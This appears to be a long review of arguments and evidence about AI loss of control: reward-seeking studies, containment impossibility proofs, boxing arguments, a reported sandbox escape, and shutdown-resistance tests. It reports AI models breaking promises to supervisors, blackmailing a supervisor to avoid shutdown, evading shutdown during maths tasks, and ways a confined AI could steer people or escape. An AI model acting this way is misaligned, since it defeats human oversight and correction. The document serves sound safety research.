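5. Some available course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward, and it can find that course.
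6. An agent much more capable than people would beat them if they tried to stop it.

The assumption about bias seems the most open to challenge for language models. One interviewer suggested training the agent with sheets of paper in front of the camera and a signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the camera explanation would still work if slightly lengthened to say that reward is what the camera sees, except when the signal is on. He allowed that enough complications of this sort might give the agent a big enough bias, and said he would like people to look into it.

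A language model may acquire some of that bias from its training text, before it receives any reward. In a vast amount of that text, people who ask for a program to be repaired actually want it repaired. But the text also includes discussions of graders, benchmarks and reward hacking. Researchers can measure which kind of text has more influence on the model's behaviour.

### Siding with the grader

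*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as basing one's behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's work. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without having any beliefs about a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it expects good behaviour to score well. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an obedient model do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers intend.

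Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader liked one style of code and users liked another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The documents covered only what each party liked, never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The team then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

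gap = rate(grader likes *f*, users like the opposite) − rate(grader likes the opposite, users like *f*)

where each rate is how often the model's code had the feature *f*. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. An earlier version with only one party in the documents had failed, because models inferred that whatever one party liked, the others would like too. Simply stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, since a capable model may take them for a test.

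To check the method, the team trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. The gap it measured was also much larger for a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards (86 percentage points) than for the unmodified original (33 points). *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second model, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, changed far less.

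The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents put two other parties in conflict.

In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Whether the late version kept to its restriction depended mostly on which grader its documents described.

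These were not the models that OpenAI released, and the size of the trend varied between sets of tasks. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had seen any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. That may be mildly encouraging, because it suggests the model could behave honestly. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo 3 probably went through much less trial-and-error training than o3, which might explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways.

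*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a training run has room for 1,000 lessons. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be practised in about 100 lessons if there are ten kinds of task, but in only one if there are 1,000 kinds. The habit of trying to work out what the grader rewards can be practised in every lesson in either case.

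*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model. In that model, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

However, varied training should also favour doing what the user asked, because that works on almost every task too. Reward-seeking scores higher only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user did not want. How far a model shifts towards reward-seeking should therefore depend on how many of its training tasks have flawed scoring, as well as on how varied the tasks are.

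Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason they might not is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a particular exploit is allowed. A model that then uses the exploit is following instructions, so training doesn't teach it to go against them.

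### Trained systems need not maximise anything

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner disputed the assumption that trained systems want reward, since they may never even represent it. One of Cohen's interviewers compared training to breeding dogs. A breeder who breeds from the dogs that do best at a task will get later dogs that are good at it, though no dog has had a treat or knows about the selection. On this view, training produces habits and preferences that happened to do well, and a machine that maximises a single number exists mainly in theory.

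There is good evidence for this view. Salib describes an agent rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the experimenters moved the agent to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove what the agents pursued in them. People are an example too. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet hardly anyone would give up eating to have more fertile grandchildren.

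Cohen has two answers. The first is that an agent facing a series of new video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can tamper with that evidence. That seems right for an agent that must discover its goal, but a language model usually gets its goal in words. The second is that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. This is less convincing, since plants are extremely good at reproducing without trying to.

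So the objection seriously weakens the magic-box argument, at least as a prediction about every trained system. It weakens the other two arguments much less. Reward hacking can be a habit in a system that maximises nothing. The argument from instrumental goals needs only a system that plans ahead and prefers some futures to others, and an agent that values keys has as much use for time and resources as one that values reward. The objection does change how far such a system would go, because one that is easily satisfied gains little by taking over a second computer once the first is enough.

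Systems learn goals other than the ones they are scored on, which is not reassuring either. The agent that collected useless keys was already doing something its designers did not intend.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine that improves itself until nobody can control it. Gans and Salib both argue that such a machine would have a reason not to improve itself. Salib notes that the AI's fears can be metaphorical, since the argument only requires a system that acts as if it had them.

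Gans starts from an economic model of a jungle, in which the stronger take whatever the weaker have. People's strength *s* runs from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) is what a person of strength *s* owns. An AI that makes itself as strong as *y*, at a cost of *c*(*y*), ends up with

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

If each increase in strength lets the AI seize more than it spends, it keeps getting stronger until it owns everything. For example, if everyone owns the same amount (*f* = 1) and *c*(*y*) = *y*²/4, it continues to *y* = 1. If *c*(*y*) = *y*², it stops at *y* = 1/2, because it would spend more on any further increase than that increase would let it seize.

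Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that only an AI specialised in gaining power can gain it. A paperclip AI begins with no power of its own, so the specialist would soon be stronger and could take everything the paperclip AI had. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips. A paperclip AI that understands this never switches the specialist on, though it will switch on AIs that only do research.

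The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement requires a separate agent. Gans acknowledges that if an AI could improve while keeping its original goals, the takeover scenario would apply again. He also argues that the paperclip AI could not solve its problem by ordering the specialist to hand over what it gained, because the specialist could never be sure that its job was finished and would keep gathering power instead of switching itself off.

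Salib's argument doesn't depend on Gans's assumptions. In his example, a paperclip AI trains a better paperclip AI using the same scoring formula. The first AI learned to make clips by bending metal, and may have come to value bending for its own sake. The second may find that casting is more efficient and come to value that. The second AI is an improvement according to the formula, but the first would see it as a rival that wastes metal on casting. Copying the formula therefore doesn't copy the goals, which are spread through the weights in a form that nobody yet knows how to read.

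Whether an AI would hold back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making sure a successor shares its goals. Salib thinks the second is the easiest and the third the hardest. If an AI gains them in order of difficulty, it will recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and will wait until it can make sure a successor shares its goals. He predicts that AI progress will plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

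This argument should lower one's confidence that an AI would rush to rebuild itself. It gives much less reason to think an AI would stay within its limits, because an agent can get out of a sandbox with the abilities it already has. Salib accepts that an AI could hack or deceive people of its own accord without self-improvement. Gans's paperclip AI also begins with no power, whereas people routinely give today's agents passwords, tools and money to spend.

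AI developers build successors whether or not the current model approves. If a model's fear of its successor stopped it from improving itself, the same fear would give it a reason to interfere with the developers' work, and to do that it would have to leave its operating space.

### Training for restraint

Training can strengthen restraint as well as cheating. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with older Claude models. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving good advice is a different task from behaving well. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases that resembled the test,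 its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, roughly as one would expect if it had learned how to pass the test.

In related work, OpenAI used trial-and-error training on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or shutdown). The training also improved behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), who worked outside OpenAI, tried to reproduce this result in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They got the same effect in a small open model, which also became less likely to misbehave when asked to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

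Jack Lindsey, who ran the introspection experiments on Claude, wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that has learned to respect restrictions in conversations about ethics may not respect them halfway through a long programming task.

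Reward-seeking makes this harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues point out that training a model not to misbehave may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that situation. The model would then pass the same tests as one that had learned restraint, and would behave differently only when it believed nobody was scoring it.

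## Could any barrier hold a more capable learner?

Training can make a system less inclined to cross its limits, but developers can't yet be sure that it has worked, so they also use barriers such as sandboxes. Another barrier is a checker, which is a person or program that looks at what the system is about to do and blocks anything harmful. Several researchers have argued that no barrier could reliably hold a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Some offer a mathematical proof.

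### The halting problem

The proof starts from the question of whether an ordinary program, run on a given input, will ever finish, or halt. A program that counts down from ten halts. A program that tests one number after another for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false. Running a program doesn't always answer the question, because one that is still going after a year might halt later.

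Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. His proof works much like the machine that lights whichever lamp was not predicted. Suppose a program called Halt could always tell. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halt answers that it will halt, and halts if Halt answers that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single method answers every case of it correctly.

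### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to AI. They imagine a perfect checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which works out whether running the program *R* in the state of the world *D* would harm people. A second program, Control, blocks *R* if it would do harm and otherwise lets it run. The proof that Harm can't exist goes as follows:

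1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anybody, and then does something that is certain to harm people.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful step only if *T* halts. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never harms anyone.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also settles whether *T* halts:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* halts on *I*

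5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

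*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the mathematics to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 Rice proved that the same difficulty affects every non-trivial question about what programs do, meaning every question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

### What the proof does not show

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker can work for all programs, but a developer needs to check only one system. As CSER points out, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable even though no checker works for every program.

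Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example also shows that people can solve particular cases. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best known program of size five ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could prove that about 40 others would never halt. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the remaining size-five cases in 2024, although the general problem remains undecidable.

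A checker can also block every program that nobody has proved safe. It would then block HaltHarm without determining whether *T* halts, but it would also block some harmless programs, possibly including the most useful ones. Such a checker doesn't meet the paper's definition of a container, which must block harmful programs and allow all others. A box that never runs anything fails the definition for the same reason, even though it would harm nobody.

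Developers can reduce that drawback by writing programs whose properties are easy to prove. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. But they show that developers can build an unlimited number of proven systems by combining a few parts with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties. One such property is halting. A neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each output. An agent may not, because its software runs the network repeatedly, but a limit on the number of steps ensures that it does.

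Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output instead of predicting what the whole program will do. If a judging program rejects an output, the filter substitutes a harmless one, so everything the filtered system releases passes the judging program's test. Writing the judging program is hard because whether an email or a chemical formula does harm depends on what people do with it, and several harmless answers may add up to a harmful one.

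CSER adds that engineers could design a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They wrote that formal verification, which means proving programs correct, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. Today's agents lend their argument some support, because many write and run programs as part of their ordinary work. But HaltHarm requires a harmful action as well as arbitrary computation. A sandbox is an attempt to leave the machine no way to do harm, in which case it doesn't matter what the machine computes.

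Real computers are also finite, whereas the halting problem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* possible states. Without outside input, it must either halt within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever, so someone who watched for long enough would know which. In practice this would usually take too long, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

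Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same point with chess. The game has a finite number of positions, about 10^44, so every question about it has a correct answer in principle, but no computer could find the answers by checking every position. He also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. A permanent certificate is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. He adds that this doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe. Here too, developers could block each rewrite until somebody proves the new version safe. He regards such measures as sacrifices because the system loses some of its freedom to improve.

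### How much remains

Any checker meant for all programs must sometimes let a harmful one through, block a harmless one, or fail to answer. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that any of them is safe, and that this has worked well enough.

They doubt, with good reason, that the same practical safety extends to superintelligence. An error rate measured on ordinary programs is an average over cases that nobody selected to fool the checker. A capable system trying to evade the checker would look for cases the checker gets wrong, and might find them however rare they were.

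Rare errors also add up without any such search, as Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out. If each of *n* actions has an independent probability *p* of a harmful mistake, then

probability of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is about 63 per cent. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on whether people can repair the damage.

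Großmann also reviews impossibility results that don't depend on infinite machines. In one, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In another, checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution. These are worst cases, as Großmann acknowledges, and a particular network may be much easier to check. But the results suggest that a developer who refused every unverified system would currently have to refuse nearly all modern AI systems.

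Harm also has to be defined, a problem the halting proof assumes is already solved. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a research proposal from 2024, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks whether an AI meets it. Großmann objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world. For example, a proof about the circuit that became a radio would have relied on the experimenters' model of the board, which left out the radio waves from the PCs.

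Mathematics rules out a perfect checker for everything, but that doesn't mean a barrier must fail. The practical difficulty of checking even one large neural network is a stronger reason for worry.

### Yampolskiy's case against control

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that humanity can't remain safely in control of a superior form of intelligence while benefiting from it. He thinks the best people can hope for is safer AI that is never 100 per cent safe. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

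| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and stops at the next rest area |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with the exercise |

The car relies less on the passenger's instructions and more on its own judgement with each step down the table. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four gives people both complete safety and complete control.

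He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Either way, he says, it isn't following the order, so it is out of control. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order. But the problem is the order itself, which a dog or an army recruit couldn't follow either. A self-driving car that responded to "Disobey!" by asking what the passenger meant wouldn't endanger anyone. The paradox also doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is, so it can't explain why a more capable AI would be harder to control.

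Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is better. He objects to a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy replies that those improved people would not be us. If their values differ from ours, an AI that serves them overrules the people who are actually alive, which is a real loss of control even if the AI's judgement is excellent.

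The two kinds in the middle don't necessarily fail. Yampolskiy is right that they are trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control, but a passenger can reasonably want a car that uses some judgement and still stops when told to. People hand decisions to doctors and pilots on similar terms. People need to be able to take those decisions back, which for an AI system depends partly on whether they could still switch it off.

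He also uses control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, to argue that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But a regulator needs to model only what it has to regulate. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without representing the furniture, and a prison wall works without representing the prisoners' thoughts. However, a wall blocks only the routes its builders knew about, and a more capable prisoner may know of others.

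Much of the disagreement is about whether to require 100 per cent safety, a standard no bridge or medicine meets. Yampolskiy answers that for risks to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety", because there may be no second chance. The stakes do justify an unusually strict standard, but a system with one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe is very different from one with one chance in three, and proving that the risk is above zero doesn't distinguish between them.

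The same applies to a more recent result. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) derive the impossibility of full control from theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel. They propose letting AI systems with different aims keep one another in check. Their experiments, ten ethical debates between language models, measured how far the models changed one another's opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether such systems could restrain one another.

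### Control over a machine that never stops learning

Another argument is that people might control an AI at first but can't do so indefinitely. EA Forum's *Limits to Control* sets out a research programme that aims to prove this for fully autonomous AI, defined as a collection of artificial components that keeps learning and maintains itself without people or other living things. To control such a system, people would have to predict its effects on the world and correct the dangerous ones. But the system keeps changing, partly in response to its own effects on the world. If only a few of its possible paths are safe for people, the argument goes, it will eventually leave them, which in practice means over hundreds of years.

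A simple calculation shows why this is plausible, and where it can fail. Suppose that the chance of control failing is *h* in every decade. Then

probability that control lasts *n* decades = (1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* at 1 per cent, the probability that control lasts a thousand years is only 37 per cent, and over a long enough time failure is practically certain. But this assumes that *h* stays the same. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the probability that control never failed would be about 98 per cent, because even an endless series of risks can have a small total if the risks shrink fast enough.

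The argument therefore needs a reason why the risk would not shrink. Its supporters answer that machines have different physical needs from living things. Components that got more of what they needed would last and multiply, so a population of machines would tend to remake its surroundings to suit machines, whatever goals people had given it. This is a serious reason to expect trouble from such a population, but it isn't a proof. One reader of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an essay on LessWrong, liked the evolutionary reasoning but complained that it showed only a tendency, not the logical necessity promised in the essay. The reader also pointed out that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with.

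People also don't have to build a machine of this kind. Today's systems depend on human engineers, power stations and chip factories, and developers can stop adjusting a model's weights. An agent that keeps notes can still change its behaviour after that, but developers can erase the notes or restore an earlier version. The argument gives more cause for worry about handing the whole economy over to machines than about a model in a sandbox.

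### A box with a slot in it

Complete isolation would avoid most of these difficulties. An AI with no connection to the outside world could do very little harm, but it would also be useless. People build AI systems to use their answers, and an AI can affect the world through the answers they use. If it designs a medicine and a factory makes it, isolating the computer does not protect the patients who take the medicine.

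Restricting how a confined AI can communicate gives only limited protection. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's suggestion that such an AI should answer only yes or no. Each answer doubles the number of messages the AI can send, so *k* answers can distinguish 2^*k* possibilities. With twenty answers, the AI can specify one plan out of more than a million. If it chose the answers to serve a purpose of its own, the people acting on them could carry out a plan they had never seen as a whole.

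The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument of this kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he wrote, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

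At that speed, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes the masters about half a minute. But if the masters take one minute to reply to a question, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the answer. It gets very little new evidence in that time, and thought alone can't reveal what kind of lock is on the door. Vinge doubted that speed was the important thing, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

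The stronger part of his argument concerns the prisoner's advice. The masters keep the prisoner because it can think of things they can't, so they often won't be able to tell whether its advice is sound. How much this matters depends on what they ask for. A simple program can check a mathematical proof step by step, however clever or untrustworthy its author. Nobody can check a plan for reforming the banks that way, because much of the evidence comes only after people have followed the plan. An AI that only wrote checkable proofs could be both useful and well confined, but most customers want AI for other work.

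Vinge also considered building rules into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous ones. This is a claim about what people would choose, so they might still be able to build a good barrier if they accepted a less able machine.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and said this one had never been truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, TIME). She thinks AI companies have not come close to paying for a secure barrier. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those inside nuclear power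 plants, which often have an air gap, meaning no physical connection to the internet. She said the nuclear industry and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe.

A nuclear plant is in some ways easier to isolate than a self-learning AI. Its control system has a fixed job, doesn't look for ways round its barriers, and can work without advising the public. But Khlaaf's comparison holds well for dangerous tests, where the developer mainly needs to know how the model performed and can cut it off from everything else. The trade-off between isolation and usefulness becomes much harsher after release, when customers want the system to read their email and run their software.

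An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI can do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports stronger containment but also wants people to prepare for a world in which even the best practices aren't good enough. They may be right about systems much more capable than today's. An escape from a sandbox connected to other computers is poor evidence either way, because it doesn't show how a model would do against the kind of separation Khlaaf describes.

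## What have controlled tests shown?

Researchers have put AI models into artificial situations to see whether they deceive people, resist shutdown or copy themselves to other computers. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies and graded the evidence for each of eight properties that published accounts treat as necessary for an AI to escape human control. They doubted the evidence for situational awareness.

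Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property itself and not, for example, how well the model remembers similar questions. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers scored each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study as speculative if it had any "insufficient" score. Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores made it strong evidence for or against the property, and fewer made it weak evidence.

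Some of the 19 studies covered several properties, so there are 25 assessments in total. The last column of the table shows the ratings that Uuk and colleagues expect a stricter grader and a more lenient one would give.

| Property | Assessments for / against | Rating | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
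| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
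| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The agent that collected useless keys showed goal misgeneralisation, which means it learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere. Strategic deception means giving people or other models false beliefs in order to achieve something.

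Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They did not calculate it from the eight ratings, because nobody has shown how the properties would combine.

The scale is also rather coarse. Nearly four fifths of the individual scores were "proceed with caution", which helps explain why six of the eight properties got the same rating. All three raters agreed on 60 per cent of the scores, and two of them agreed on all but one of the rest. But raters who usually choose the middle option will often agree by chance. Their agreement was only 0.24 on one standard measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.67 on another that is better suited to lopsided scores.

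The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and it may over-represent striking results. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than experiments in which nothing happened. They argue that this makes their cautious verdict more credible, since they rated the evidence weak even though their selection favoured alarming findings. This argument is only partly convincing. The ratings were weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, and choosing the most striking ones does not make them less artificial.

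No study in the review scored "reasonable" for external validity. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps no study responsibly could, because testing whether a model can spread across the internet would require letting it try. The missing evidence is therefore not a sign that a model has or lacks this ability.

The best-known experiment in the collection illustrates the reviewers' worry. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models in similar scenarios. Uuk and colleagues object that the design made a harmful act the only way for a model to protect its goal, and that models sometimes reasoned about the company's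 interests rather than their own. The blackmail might therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle they were given.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested models in a simpler situation in 2025. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, a model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got round the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

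The results depended heavily on the instructions. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade stated that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

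Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought that the models were simply unsure which of two orders took priority. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), the team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The team was stricter than Palisade and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only paused to save its answers.

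| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The third version also told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing at all in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. A perfect score in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, a run of 1,000 without a failure would still happen about one time in twenty:

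(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

But it does rule out anything like the original rates under those instructions.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. In a third of its failures in the first version, and in 89 per cent of its rarer failures in the second, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One member of the team compared this to an escape room where a voice says that picking up the key will end the game. Many people would assume that the real puzzle was to get the key anyway.

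Readers of the study objected that this explains less than it seems to. They said nobody had asked the models to protect themselves. The models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them finishing the maths, the kind of reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and clearer instructions merely gave them a stronger reason to comply. The DeepMind side answered that a model that adopts whatever goal it receives is importantly different from one that carries its own goal from task to task, and that people can restrain the first through its instructions. One reader pointed to Anthropic's blackmail study, in which most models resorted to blackmail even without an explicit goal, and even when their replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

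The experiment gives little evidence that these models have a survival instinct that overrides orders. But it does show that a model can treat a harmless task as a reason to resist shutdown when its instructions are ambiguous, and the people who write instructions can't foresee every ambiguity. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this and call it a risk of accidents. They don't expect their wording to work everywhere.

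BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, by a participant in a one-week course project, describes a later repetition of Palisade's test with similar results. In 100 runs on o4-mini with an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted about 15 per cent of the time, compared with the 23.4 per cent that Palisade had reported. With so small a sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. The model never resisted when given DeepMind's clearer wording.

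Thorstad gives further reasons not to draw large conclusions from Palisade's work. It used a single task, in which continuing would have harmed nobody, and most of the resistance after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 is fair only for the runs with that instruction. Without it, three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time, and users asking for help with maths don't normally mention shutdown.

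### An order that the agent can check

An agent may also have a good reason to ignore an order to stop, because attackers plant false instructions in the files and web pages that agents read. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore let agents verify a digital signature showing that the order came from their real operator. In each test, the researchers inserted one of six shutdown messages at one of ten points in a recording of programming work, then watched what the agent tried to do next. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models and 150 recordings.

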